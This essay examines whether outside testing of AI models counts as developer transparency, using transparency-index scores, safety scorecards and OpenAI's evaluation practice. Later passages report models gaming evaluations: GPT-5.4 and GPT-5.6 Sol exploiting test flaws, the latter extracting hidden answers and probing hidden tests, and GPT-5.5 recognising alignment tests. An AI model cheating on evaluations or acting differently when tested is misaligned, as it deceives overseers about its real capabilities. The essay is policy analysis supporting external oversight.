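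The definitions also treat payment differently. Under the 2023 rules, a contract raised doubts about whether an evaluator was independent enough to count. One of the two current indicators specifically covers contracted evaluators, so a developer can earn the point by disclosing the relationship. The exams that earned OpenAI its third-party capabilities point would probably earn nothing today, because a bar exam is not a risk evaluation.

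### Who earned the points in 2025

AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI earned the point for disclosing their contracted risk evaluators. Only IBM and Writer earned the point for disclosing who had evaluated the model before deployment.

The second result follows from the totals that Wan and colleagues give for each group. Writer, for example, earned two of the five risk points, one of them for listing the risks it had considered. It didn't earn the points for evaluating those risks, for reproducibility or for contracted evaluators, so its other point must be the pre-deployment one. The same process of elimination gives the rest of the table.

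| Developer (model) | Contracted risk evaluators disclosed | Pre-deployment evaluators disclosed | All risk indicators, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM (Granite 3.3) | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| AI21 Labs (Jamba 1.6) | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Anthropic (Claude 4) | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| OpenAI (o3) | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Amazon (Nova Premier) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Writer (Palmyra X5) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| DeepSeek (R1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Google (Gemini 2.5) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
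| Meta (Llama 4) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Alibaba, Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI's zero is the most surprising score, because few developers have named more outside assessors. The o3 system card lists METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, and reports that the US and UK government institutes also had early access. The team evidently required more than a list of names, even though the short definition covers only who did the testing.

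The scorers were just as strict on the related "specialized access" indicator, which covers early or deeper access that the general public doesn't get. A developer has to say whether it gives such access and roughly how many users have it in academia, industry, non-profits and government. OpenAI scored zero because its list of testers might not have been complete.

Anthropic also scored zero on it. The company said that the US and UK institutes were the only government bodies with early access to Claude 4, but it wouldn't say how many customers had early access. It objected that this number didn't clearly reflect how responsible the company was being. That is a fair point about responsibility, but the index is supposed to measure what a developer reveals.

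These scores are a poor guide to which models outsiders have tested, because a zero can mean either that nobody outside the company tested the model or that several organisations did and the developer's account of the tests fell short. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave government testers early access but scored zero on the pre-deployment indicator. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses and rarely come up in debates about dangerous AI, earned the point.

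The 2025 edition, published in December of that year, was still the latest on Bommasani and colleagues' website in late July 2026.

### The same test on a safety scorecard

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, released its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. The index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The Information Sharing domain includes whether a company publishes its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives a model) and whether it reports serious incidents. Outside testing comes under a separate domain, Risk Assessment, along with the company's own tests for dangerous capabilities.

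Three of the six indicators in Risk Assessment concern outsiders. One covers bug bounties, which are rewards for people who find and report flaws. Another, on pre-deployment testing, measures whether "independent, unaffiliated experts are given meaningful access" to a model before release. The third covers independent review, in which outside experts check and criticise the quality and accuracy of the company's own safety evaluations. This is close to what auditing researchers call verification, and neither edition of the Stanford-led questions has an indicator quite like it.

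A panel of seven experts reads the evidence that the Future of Life Institute has collected, and each member gives letter grades in the domains he or she knows best. Reviewers grade whole domains and can weigh the indicators within them however they like. The institute averages the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averages the six domain grades to get an overall grade. If a reviewer weighed all six Risk Assessment indicators equally, pre-deployment testing would make up one thirty-sixth of the overall grade, or just under 3%. Another reviewer could consider it the most important of the six, and readers can't tell because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

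This flexibility lets the panel consider how good a test was. Experts can give more credit for three weeks with a model and its raw reasoning than for a few days of API access, which isn't possible with a yes-or-no question. But nobody can trace a particular test to a particular point, as one can with ARC's test and GPT-4.

OpenAI does much better on the institute's index. It leads the Risk Assessment domain, which the institute attributes to a broader set of evaluations and varied work with external testers, but its grade is only a C+, the same as Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's. On the Stanford-led index a few months earlier, OpenAI's outside testing hadn't earned it the pre-deployment point. The two indexes covered different models, but the bigger difference is that the institute's reviewers judged whether a company has its models properly tested, while the Stanford-led team judged how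 fully it had told the public about the testers.

Disclosure affects the Risk Assessment grade, even though the domain is meant to grade practice. The institute relies mostly on public documents, and it says that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true. A company that doesn't publish an outside test gets credit for it only if it reports the test in the institute's survey, which five of the nine companies answered this time.

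An outside test can also appear under more than one heading in the same scorecard. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of the evidence for the 2025 edition of its scorecard, recorded that one developer's only tests for deception and scheming came from Apollo Research. The 2026 edition classes that indicator as internal testing. The same 2025 evidence, under the heading "Transparency Overview", recorded that two of the 122 pages in Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 dealt with external evaluations.

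In 2026 the institute also began using its survey to ask companies about their financial and governance ties to evaluators, and whether each evaluator depends commercially on the company. It wants to record all outside testing and judge each evaluator's independence separately. The 2023 index used a single yes or no for both, so hired exam contractors counted as third parties.

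## The view that outside testing is a form of transparency

Anyone who gives a developer transparency points for an outside test assumes that testing is related to transparency, which can mean one of two things. In the strong form, the test itself is transparency, so a developer becomes more transparent as soon as it lets outsiders examine its model. In the weak form, only the published result counts. If Tarn tests Merrow's model and nobody else hears about it, Merrow has become more transparent under the strong form but not under the weak one.

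There are good arguments for the view, but most of them support only the weak form.

### Claims that outsiders can check

The main argument is that a disclosure is useful only if people have reason to believe it. A developer may say that its model can't carry out a cyberattack because this is true, because it tested the model badly, or because it would rather not admit what it found. Readers can't tell which from the statement alone.

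Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and 58 co-authors developed this argument in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. By 2020 many AI companies had published ethical principles, but outsiders had few ways to check whether the companies followed them. They drew a comparison with air travel, where passengers rely on the technology, laws and institutions behind airline safety rather than the manufacturer's advertising. Brundage and his co-authors wanted developers to make "verifiable claims", falsifiable statements that people can assess with evidence and arguments. A promise to act in society's interests is too vague to assess in this way. Merrow's claim that its model completed 14 of 40 long software tasks is precise enough, but only someone with access to the model can check it.

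Brundage and colleagues borrowed a method from the nuclear and aviation industries that separates a claim from the evidence for it and from the argument that connects the two. Merrow claims that its model can't do long software work reliably, and its evidence is the score of 14 out of 40. The argument is that Merrow tried hard enough to bring out the model's best performance. When Tarn gets 22 out of 40 with better elicitation, the 14 is still an accurate report of Merrow's test, but the argument fails. A reader who had seen only Merrow's score could not have noticed this.

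The report gives three reasons for wanting developers to make claims that outsiders can check. People affected by AI deserve to be able to scrutinise what developers tell them. Users and policymakers can demand more once they can see which developers meet a standard. And developers that can't check one another's conduct may cut corners on safety to keep up.

The index team included outside evaluations for a similar reason. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that reproducible tests and independent assessment "enable open science and external verification of developers' claims about their models". Two years later, Wan and colleagues found that developers ran many evaluations of their main models, but that these were of limited value to outsiders, partly because only some companies let third parties test a model before release.

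An invented example shows how much outside testing can raise a reader's confidence in a developer's claim. Suppose 100 developers each have a new model, and 80 of the models can't carry out a cyberattack on their own. The developers of those 80 models say so, and 15 of the other 20 developers falsely say the same, through carelessness or dishonesty. A reader who sees the claim should be about 84% confident in it (80 out of 95), barely more than the 80% they could have assumed without it. Now suppose outsiders test all 95 models and publish their results, which contradict 12 of the 15 false claims and none of the true ones. Of the remaining claims, about 96% are true (80 out of 83).

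The improvement depends on publishing the test results. If the testers report only to the developers, and the developers don't change their claims, the reader stays at 84%. A conscientious developer might withdraw a false claim after a private test, which would make the remaining claims more reliable. But readers who didn't know about the tests would have no reason to trust those claims more.

Checking a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private, is also easier than the argument implies. Once the model is on sale, anyone can query it and publish the answers. Special access matters most before release and for questions that the public version can't settle. If the public version refuses to write an attack program, for example, a customer can't easily tell whether the model is unable to write one or has been trained not to. OpenAI has given some outside testers versions with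 fewer safeguards to find out.

### Questions the developer did not ask

A developer can disclose only what it knows. Publishing every test it ran wouldn't inform readers about a danger it never looked for. An outside tester can choose its own questions and so add to what can be disclosed.

Writing about red teaming, Brundage and colleagues observed that developers often fail to anticipate the risks of their own systems, and that people who didn't build a system may find it easier to think like an attacker. In *Early access for safety testing*, an invitation to researchers, OpenAI said it hoped outsiders would bring fresh perspectives and develop new evaluations. The company also told NIST, the US standards agency, that no single organisation can easily hire leading experts in every subject that matters for AI safety. It had therefore worked with outside biosecurity specialists, who helped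 design the tasks and grade the answers for one study.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that high scores might lead OpenAI to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered correctly, which suggests that it wasn't underperforming on purpose. But when Apollo read the model's reasoning, it found moderate or stronger signs in 52% of these runs that the model recognised a test of its alignment, and none in the comparison runs. This makes the correct answers less reassuring. OpenAI could have run such a test itself, so the example doesn't prove that outsiders find what insiders miss.

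This argument assumes that the outsider's test differs from the developer's, which isn't true of all outside work. In its November 2025 post on external testing, OpenAI described three kinds of work. Outside teams apply their own methods to an open-ended question only in the first kind, independent evaluations. In methodology reviews, outsiders examine how OpenAI ran its own tests. In expert probing, specialists try the model on their own realistic scenarios and fill in a survey about how much it helped.

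OpenAI used a methodology review for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. It wanted to know how dangerous the model could become if someone retrained it for harm, so it did the retraining itself. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat this, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to criticise its methods instead. It changed the final experiment in response to their comments, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. This is good evidence for the argument about checking claims, but weaker evidence for the argument about new questions, because OpenAI had already chosen the question.

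Outside tests may also be growing more like the developer's own. By May 2026 OpenAI was giving evaluators specific advice on how to get the best performance from its models, and asking those who test capabilities to include at least one baseline run through Codex, its coding tool. Both steps probably make the tests better, but an evaluator that follows the developer's advice closely is more likely to miss the same problems as the developer.

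Even a surprising discovery doesn't make anything more transparent to the public unless they learn about it. If Tarn finds a danger that Merrow had missed and tells only Merrow, the public knows no more than before.

### Facts too sensitive to publish

Some information shouldn't be public. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model and strip out its safeguards. A detailed report on how a model was tested for knowledge of biological weapons might help someone build one. Brundage and colleagues accept that developers have good reasons to protect dangerous information, personal data and commercial secrets, but they worry that developers will also use these reasons to avoid scrutiny. They therefore proposed giving outside auditors privileged access.

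This argument comes closer than the others to supporting the strong form of the view. The public can't see the underlying facts, so the outside evaluator looks at them on the public's behalf. The argument also fits the report's definition of transparency as making information available to "actors both inside and outside the organization". That definition doesn't mention the public, so Merrow would meet it by letting Tarn examine its weights, even before Tarn wrote anything.

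The argument requires testers who are free to report at least a conclusion. If they can't tell anyone what they found, the public learns no more than it would from a company's private internal tests. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. One excerpt requires the tester to get written approval before publishing and treats the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. Another is less restrictive about results from versions that the public can use. Under these terms, testers are least free to report their findings when nobody else can test the model. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and several testers have published reports after such a review.

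The public also needs a reason to trust the tester. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors need strong professional and reputational incentives to tell the truth, and that governments and civil society should hold them to account. They considered licensing auditors but doubted that one licence could cover such a varied field. They also suggested that auditors might publish their results to increase confidence in the audit, on the model of Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation. In their scheme, then, publication mainly helps people judge the auditor, and an audit could still count as one without it.

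### What OpenAI says outside tests are for

OpenAI usually describes outside testing as a way to check or improve its own work. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had worked with METR and Apollo Research to strengthen its assessments of the most serious risks. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the company said that outside testers "add an additional layer of validation for key risks" and that it reports their findings in system cards "where possible and relevant". Its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* uses nearly the same words as the survey answer, and none of these passages mentions transparency.

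OpenAI uses the word "transparency" in two senses in its November 2025 post. It calls letting some testers read a model's reasoning an "increased transparency step", although only those testers could see more as a result. Elsewhere in the post, transparency means publishing summaries of outside tests in system cards and helping testers publish their own reports. The first sense fits the strong form of the view, and the second fits the weak form.

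OpenAI's playbook of May 2026 describes outside tests as additional evidence for claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards, and it also does not use the word transparency. But it is more detailed about what a reader should be able to learn. OpenAI recommends that reports specify which claim the test was meant to support, which version and tools the evaluator used, how much time and computing power the test took, and how the evaluator looked for misleading results. Companies and evaluators could still leave out details for security or confidentiality.

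One of OpenAI's examples shows why such details matter. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR stopped counting them. Reporting only the first number would have overstated the model's ability by about a factor of two, while reporting only the second would have hidden how much the result depended on the decision not to count those successes. If companies and evaluators followed the playbook, the public would probably learn more from outside tests than it does now, whether or not the tests were called transparency.

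OpenAI is only one developer, and others may think about outside testing differently. It also has a commercial interest in such testing, because customers and regulators are more likely to believe its safety claims if outsiders support them. That doesn't make its reasons wrong, but it gives OpenAI a stronger incentive to publicize a reassuring test than a worrying one.

### Who holds which form

Bommasani and colleagues mostly hold the weak form, since their 2023 points for outside tests of capabilities and risks required published results. The points for limitations and mitigations seem to be exceptions, because they required only that outside testing be possible. The limitations point is less of an exception, since a developer could earn it by letting anyone query and study its model. Access for everyone is much closer to disclosure than access for one tester under a confidentiality agreement,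 because people can publish what they find without asking the developer.

When the team launched the index, it announced that it took "a broad view of what constitutes transparency". The view is broad in the subjects it covers, but the examples in AI as Normal Technology's *How Transparent Are Foundation Model Developers?* (2023) are all things a developer could disclose, such as the wages of the people who prepare training data, so the statement is not clear support for the strong form. Wan and colleagues hold a more limited version of the weak form, since their definitions cover only who did the testing.

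Brundage and colleagues' position is less clear. Their definition of transparency allows the strong form of the view, but they never argue for it. They care mainly about whether people can check what developers say. They describe measures such as better documentation as increasing transparency, but discuss outside auditing separately. They might reasonably reply that, as long as audits happen, it doesn't matter what people call them.

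It does matter to someone comparing developers. Suppose one company lets ten organisations test its model under confidentiality agreements and publishes nothing, while another publishes all its own results but allows no outside testing. On the strong form of the view, the first company could rank as more transparent, even though the public knows nothing about its model. Few people who call for transparency from AI companies would accept that ranking.

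## The view that testing is something other than transparency

The case against counting tests as transparency starts from a critique of the index that Nathan Lambert, SE Gyges, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron published in October 2023, the month the index came out. It appeared in Lambert's newsletter and on the blog of EleutherAI, an open-source group that builds language models. They argue that the index really measures how well a company has documented a commercial product. They think some of what it rewards is useful but isn't transparency.

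The critics disclosed that they had worked on BLOOM-Z, one of the ten models in the index, or belonged to institutions that had. BLOOM-Z came from BigScience, an open research collaboration that released both the model's weights and its training data. Bommasani and colleagues gave it 53 points out of 100, while the critics' own corrected count was 85. Two members of the index team had also contributed to BigScience, so both sides of the dispute included people who had worked on open models.

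### What the critics mean by transparency

Lambert defines transparency as "openness in good faith". The critics say that machine learning researchers generally consider a project more transparent if it openly releases its data, model and evaluation procedures. Another team can then examine what went into the model, run it and repeat the tests. By the critics' count, a developer could focus on these releases and still score as low as 30 on the index.

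The critics also complain that releasing weights and training data is worth only three points out of 100. The index team replied that publishing a model's weights helps a developer earn six points, but the critics found that GPT-4 had earned five of those six even though OpenAI keeps its weights private. So publishing the weights was worth one extra point, or perhaps slightly more in practice, because anyone with the weights can work out the model's size. Bommasani and colleagues had partly conceded this in their own report, where they wrote that the index might greatly undervalue the release of weights, data and code.

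GPT-4 is a good example for the critics. OpenAI said its technical report would give no details about the model's size, hardware, training data or training method, yet the index gave it a score of 48. The critics say researchers would give it zero. Their objection to 48 is understandable, but zero seems too low even by their own standard, since OpenAI did publish benchmark results and some of its testing methods.

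The critics blame the score partly on a definition of transparency that changes from question to question. Some questions concern terms of service, measures to reduce harm, and evaluations of whether a model is trustworthy. They call these "useful things to evaluate" but say nobody should confuse them with transparency.

The critique never mentions the question about outside capability tests. It mentions an outside evaluation indicator only once, as part of a complaint that the team gave a model's limitations extra weight by asking several questions about them. Anyone who uses the critique to argue against awarding a point for outside tests is therefore extending it. The extension is natural, because if evaluating its own model doesn't make a developer more transparent, it's hard to see why having someone else evaluate it would.

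But the critics themselves list evaluation procedures among the things a transparent project releases. If Tarn published its tasks, prompts and scores for Merrow's model, the critics would presumably count that as transparency, although Tarn would deserve much of the credit. Their argument applies best when a developer gets points merely because a test took place.

### The gun seller's pamphlets

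The critics argue that a developer doesn't become more transparent by writing fifty pages about the harm its model might do. They compare such a developer to a gun seller who hands out pamphlets about firearm injuries. The pamphlets may or may not be a good idea, they say, but they don't make the seller more transparent. The critics consider AI safety research extremely valuable, but distinct from transparency.

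The gun seller analogy works well against general warnings. A buyer learns nothing about a particular seller's guns from a pamphlet about gunshot wounds, and a warning that a model sometimes makes things up would be true of any language model. The 2023 rules did reward something quite similar to the pamphlet, because a developer could earn the point for describing risks with any clear description of several risks, even an incomplete one.

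But a pamphlet could also say that one of the seller's pistols sometimes fires when dropped. This warning about injury would still be disclosure, because it would tell buyers something important about the product that the seller could have hidden.

The critics don't extend the analogy to outside tests, but one can. Suppose the seller sends the pistol to an independent laboratory, which drops it 100 times and finds that it fires four times. If the laboratory publishes this result, buyers know more about the pistol. If it reports only to the seller, buyers learn nothing, and a shop sign that says "independently tested" might even mislead them. So the analogy is a good objection to giving transparency points for private tests or for bare announcements that a test took place, but a poor objection to giving them for published results.

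### Disclosure and good conduct

The index team has a reasonable answer to the charge that its definition keeps changing. Bommasani and colleagues say they award points for disclosing a practice, whether or not the practice is good. A developer that discloses paying its data workers one cent an hour would earn the point for wages, while one that pays $20 an hour but doesn't disclose it would not. The team used this example to warn readers against treating the index as a measure of responsibility.

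The same principle applies to describing safeguards, since a developer can earn that point by admitting that it has none. But it doesn't apply to evaluating trustworthiness, one of the critics' own examples, where a developer earns the point only if it has a rigorous evaluation to report. The point for outside capability tests works the same way. If the wages question did too, a developer would have to pay well and publish the figure to earn the point. By the index team's own principle, then, the outside test point mixes conduct with disclosure.

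The team could reply that nobody can publish the results of a test that never happened. That is equally true of a developer's own tests. Anyone who would remove the point for outside testing because it depends on conduct should probably also remove the points for internal evaluations. The critics might not want to go that far, given how much they value published evaluation procedures.

Later editions of the index met some of the critics' complaints. One complaint concerned BLOOM-Z, which in 2023 did not get the point for disclosing who owned the computers used to train it, although the critics say its research paper contained this information. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, say they asked developers to submit reports partly to remove the worry that the scorers had missed something online. They also replaced BLOOM-Z with StarCoder,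 another open model, so we don't know how BLOOM-Z would have scored under the new procedure.

The 2025 edition moved closer to the critics' idea of transparency. In 2023, a developer could sometimes earn the point for reproducible evaluations just by explaining why outsiders couldn't reproduce them, but by 2025 it had to publish its code and prompts. Wan and colleagues say they based the new indicators on recent research, developments in the AI industry and what they had learned from the original set, so it's unclear how much the critique influenced them.

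### Outside testing as oversight

Another argument for this view is that outside testing belongs with auditing and other kinds of oversight, whose purpose is to let someone hold a company to account. On this account, transparency supplies some of the information that oversight needs but is separate from it.

A developer can be accountable without being transparent, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a government inspector can demand Merrow's test records and block the release of its model, but can't publish anything. This makes Merrow more accountable, but the public still doesn't know what the tests found.

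Bommasani and colleagues, the team behind the index, say that more information won't necessarily make the digital world fairer by itself, but that it can help if independent auditors, other experts and affected communities are involved. Iyer (2023), in *Looking Beyond the Black Box*, describes the index as a resource that governments and civil society groups can use to hold AI companies to account, which suggests that accountability comes from how others use the information.

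Research on algorithmic audits, which are outside examinations of automated systems, also treats testing as part of a larger process. Raji and colleagues' definition of an audit implies that a score isn't enough without a standard to compare it with and someone to act if the system falls short. Bommasani and colleagues cite Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, among others, for the related point that organisations often keep their bad practices unless the public or the government pressures them.

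This is a good account of what outside testing could become, but not of most tests that developers have arranged so far. METR, for example, has said that its work on GPT-4 and Claude wasn't an audit. If the GPT-4 test had stayed private, it would have been advice that OpenAI could ignore, rather than transparency or oversight.

A test can also serve as both oversight and transparency. Companies listed on a stock exchange publish their accounts with an auditor's opinion on them. The audit is a form of oversight, and the published opinion also gives investors information. Similarly, even if outside testing belongs with oversight, publishing the results can still make a developer more transparent.

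### Transparency-washing

Whether people call a test "transparency" matters, because the word is praise and companies can use it to avoid harder questions. The legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute calls this transparency-washing. In a passage that Bommasani and colleagues quote, she writes that a focus on transparency can act as "an obfuscation and redirection from more substantive and fundamental questions", such as how much power large technology companies have.

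Bommasani and colleagues accept that companies could misuse their index by improving their scores to look responsible, or by arguing that disclosure rules make stricter regulation unnecessary. They tell policymakers that transparency is no substitute for changes in what companies do.

The critics think the index makes the problem worse. They point out that a company could score 82 by copying what other companies already disclose, and they call the index "a mostly pay-to-win game" for companies that can hire enough people to write documentation. The later results only partly support this. A company does need to care about its score and put effort into it, but it doesn't seem to need a great deal of money. When developers began submitting their own reports in 2024, AI21 Labs, a start-up, gained 50 points, while OpenAI gained one.

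Zalnieriute's quoted remark is about technology companies that vocally support transparency. It doesn't mention outside testing, but the same worry could apply there. In 2023, GPT-4 earned two points for published outside evaluations, which offset two that OpenAI lost by withholding the model's size and the computing power used to train it. A reader who looks only at the total might think that OpenAI had told the public more about GPT-4 than it had.

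A developer could also advertise outside tests as proof of openness while revealing very little. This seems less of a problem so far, at least at OpenAI, which usually describes outside tests as a check on its own work. There is more reason to worry about scores that add tests and disclosures together.

### Models that anyone can test

The disagreement is clearest for open-weight models, which anyone can download. The index treated the two kinds of openness differently, as Bommasani and colleagues' 2023 scores for BLOOM-Z and GPT-4 show.

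| 2023 index | BLOOM-Z | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Resources used to build the model, out of 32 | 21 | 7 |
| The model itself, out of 33 | 16 | 20 |
| Distribution and use, out of 35 | 16 | 21 |
| **Total, out of 100** | **53** | **48** |
| Weights available to outsiders | 1 | 0 |
| Third parties have evaluated its capabilities | 0 | 1 |
| Third parties have evaluated its risks | 0 | 1 |
| Third parties can evaluate its limitations | 1 | 1 |

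On the index, BLOOM-Z scored much higher than GPT-4 on questions about how its makers had built it. But GPT-4 scored higher on questions about the model itself, even though outsiders could download BLOOM-Z and could only send prompts to GPT-4. Both models got the point for limitations, since outsiders could study either one, but only GPT-4 got the points for outside tests of capabilities and risks.

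Only OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs earned the point for outside capability tests in 2023. All three had closed models, and none of the three developers with open models earned it. With so few developers, this could easily be chance. If the three points had gone to developers at random, those with open models would have received none about 29% of the time. But the pattern fits the critics' claim that the index favours companies that sell access to closed models.

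After an open-weight model is released, anyone with the necessary skill and equipment can test it, retrain it, publish the results and let others repeat the work, so its developer doesn't need a pre-release tester to be transparent about what the model can do. METR, for example, didn't need the companies' help to test DeepSeek and Qwen models. Special access for a chosen tester matters most for transparency when everyone else is shut out. Awarding a point for such access can therefore reward a closed developer for partly solving a problem that an open developer doesn't have.

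In arguing for open weights, the critics say that outsiders without the weights and training data often have to take a developer's word for its claims about its model. This helps explain why outside tests are still useful for closed models, even though a tester who can publish is a poor substitute for letting everyone check.

However, open weights don't guarantee that anyone will run the tests. Many models attract little attention, and some tests, such as OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss, need equipment that few outsiders have. A published pre-release test would give the public results it might otherwise wait months for or never get.

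The weights also reveal little about how a developer made its model. Wan and colleagues found that among the open developers in the 2025 index, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Anyone could download DeepSeek's R1 and measure its abilities, but the download wouldn't include a description of the training data or the people who prepared it. An outside capability test wouldn't provide that information either. The critics would agree that weights aren't enough, since they also want the data and the evaluation procedures.

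Testing before release may matter more for the safety of an open model than of a closed one. If someone discovers a dangerous ability after release, the developer can restrict access to a closed model but can't take back open weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. This is a strong reason for outsiders to test an open model before release, but it would be just as strong if they reported their findings only to the developer.

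## Does an outside test add to the developer's own?

The third view is that outside testing mostly repeats what the developer has already done. One version of this view is that an index may be counting the same information twice if it gives a developer one point for testing its model and another because an outsider tested the same thing. The other is that if Tarn tests the same model as Merrow on similar tasks, it will usually get similar results, so it's fair to ask what the second test adds.

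The first complaint depends partly on the second. If readers can learn something from an outside test that they couldn't learn from the developer's own, it is reasonable to give the outside test a separate point.

### Two points for one piece of information

The scoring complaint comes from the 2023 critique of the Stanford-led index by Lambert and his co-authors. In the version on EleutherAI's blog, they argue that the index team asked several yes-or-no questions about the same topic, giving separate points for what were really levels of a single question. For example, the index asks separately whether the developer describes a model's limitations, whether it demonstrates them, and whether third parties can evaluate them. On unintentional harm, one question covers the developer's evaluation and the next covers whether outsiders can reproduce it. The critics say this gave some topics extra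 weight, and that the team never discussed the choice.

The charge extends easily to the pair that matters most here, a developer's own capability test and an outsider's.

Stanford CRFM's 2024 scores for GPT-4 don't fit the idea that the two questions are levels of one question, because a developer would then have to earn the lower point before the higher one.

| Topic | Points for what OpenAI did itself | Third-party point |
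|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Evaluation: 1 | 1 |
| Risks | Evaluation of unintentional harm: 0. Evaluation of intentional harm: 0 | 1 |
| Limitations | Description: 1. Demonstration: 0 | 1 |

OpenAI earned both points for capabilities. For risks, it earned the point for outside evaluation but neither point for its own evaluations. For limitations, it missed only the middle level. The scorers also gave it a point for making its evaluation of intentional harm reproducible, though they gave the evaluation itself zero. Writer's 2025 scores on risks show the same pattern.

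The 2023 scores also limit how much double counting there could have been. Only three of the ten developers earned the point for outside capability tests that year, so the other seven can't have received credit twice for a capability test.

The critics have a stronger case about weight, since GPT-4's exam results helped to justify two of its five capabilities points. It is fair to give more credit to a developer that lets others repeat or check its tests, but a single question scored from zero to three would have made the extra weight obvious. The 2025 edition removed this particular overlap by dropping the question about outside capability tests.

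### What a second test is worth

Whether an outside test adds information depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the developer's test and how far readers can trust the developer to report its own result. The following example uses invented numbers to show the effect of each separately.

Suppose 10% of new models have some dangerous ability. A test detects the ability in 80% of the models that have it and raises a false alarm for 5% of the models that don't. Of 1,000 new models, 100 have the ability and 900 don't.

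1. **The developers test their models and report honestly.** The tests miss 20 of the 100 dangerous models and clear 855 of the 900 safe ones. That makes 875 negative results, 20 of them wrong, so a model with a negative result still has about a 2.3% chance of being dangerous.
2. **An outsider tests those 875 models, and its mistakes are independent of the developers'.** It misses 20% of the 20 dangerous models, which is 4, and clears 95% of the 855 safe ones, which is about 812. The chance of danger after two negatives is 4 in 816, or about 0.5%.
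3. **The outsider makes exactly the same mistakes as the developers.** It clears the same 875 models, and the chance stays at 2.3%.
4. **There is no outsider, and the developers hide 30% of their positive results by reporting them as negative.** The tests flagged 80 dangerous models and 45 safe ones, so 24 dangerous models and about 14 safe ones join the 875. There are now 44 dangerous models among about 912 reported negatives, or 4.8%.
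5. **An independent outsider tests those 912 models and publishes everything.** It misses about 9 of the 44 dangerous models and clears about 825 of the safe ones. The chance of danger falls to about 1.1%.

In the last combination, developers hide results and the outsider makes the same mistakes they do. The outsider then flags every model whose positive result a developer hid, so only the original 875 remain and the chance is 2.3% again.

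| Chance that a model is dangerous after negative results | No outside test | Outside test with the same errors | Outside test with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers report honestly | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Developers hide 30% of positive results | 4.8% | 2.3% | 1.1% |

An outside test can therefore catch both errors and concealment. An outsider that copies the developer's test exactly will catch all the concealment and none of the errors, while an independent outsider catches 80% of each. The redundancy view holds only in the top middle box of the table, where the developer is honest and the outsider repeats its mistakes. Readers usually can't tell whether a developer is honest, so even an exact repeat is useful to them, as long as the outsider can publish the result.

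A developer can hide a worrying result without lying. A team that gets one shortly before a launch may persuade itself that the result was a fluke and rerun the test until the result looks acceptable.

Real outsiders fall somewhere between the last two columns, which assume that the outsider misses either 20% or all of the dangerous models that an honest developer missed. If the outsider misses 60% of them, 12 dangerous models remain among about 824, or 1.5%. The remaining risk is roughly 2.3% multiplied by the share of the developer's misses that the outsider also misses.

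In the example, even the fully independent outsider in step 2 agrees with the developers' negative results 93% of the time, because most of those results are correct. A long run of outside results that match the developer's therefore isn't good evidence that outside tests are redundant, since we should expect one whether or not they are. In the other 7% of cases the outsider raises an alarm, and about 27% of those alarms are right (16 out of 59). Such an alarm is far from proof, but it raises the chance of danger more than tenfold, which is a good reason to look again before release.

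### GPT-5.6 Sol: an outside test without a usable number

METR had good access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when it tested the model in June 2026, but still couldn't get a reliable result. It was trying to measure the model's time horizon, as it had done for GPT-5. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, and records how consistently the model finishes each one.

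GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, to get a better score. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. On others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. The rate of detected cheating was higher than for any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software.

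The estimate depends almost entirely on how one scores these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work, so we learn very little from that estimate. This is partly because few of the tasks are long. This version of the task set had 228 tasks when METR (2026) released it in January, and 31 of them took eight hours or more, double the number in the previous version. If the model cheats on several of the long tasks and METR discards those attempts, very little data is left to distinguish a 20-hour model from a 200-hour one.

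None of the three rules is clearly right. A model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the task, so counting the theft as a success makes it look too capable. But it might have been able to do the task honestly if it hadn't found the shortcut, so counting the theft as a failure may make it look too weak. METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. The choice of rule changed the estimate by a factor of more than 20 this time, compared with a factor of two for GPT-5.4.

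METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and didn't meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. But it based this largely on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. On the main question, the outside evaluator relied on the developer's own measurements, so its errors were far from independent of OpenAI's.

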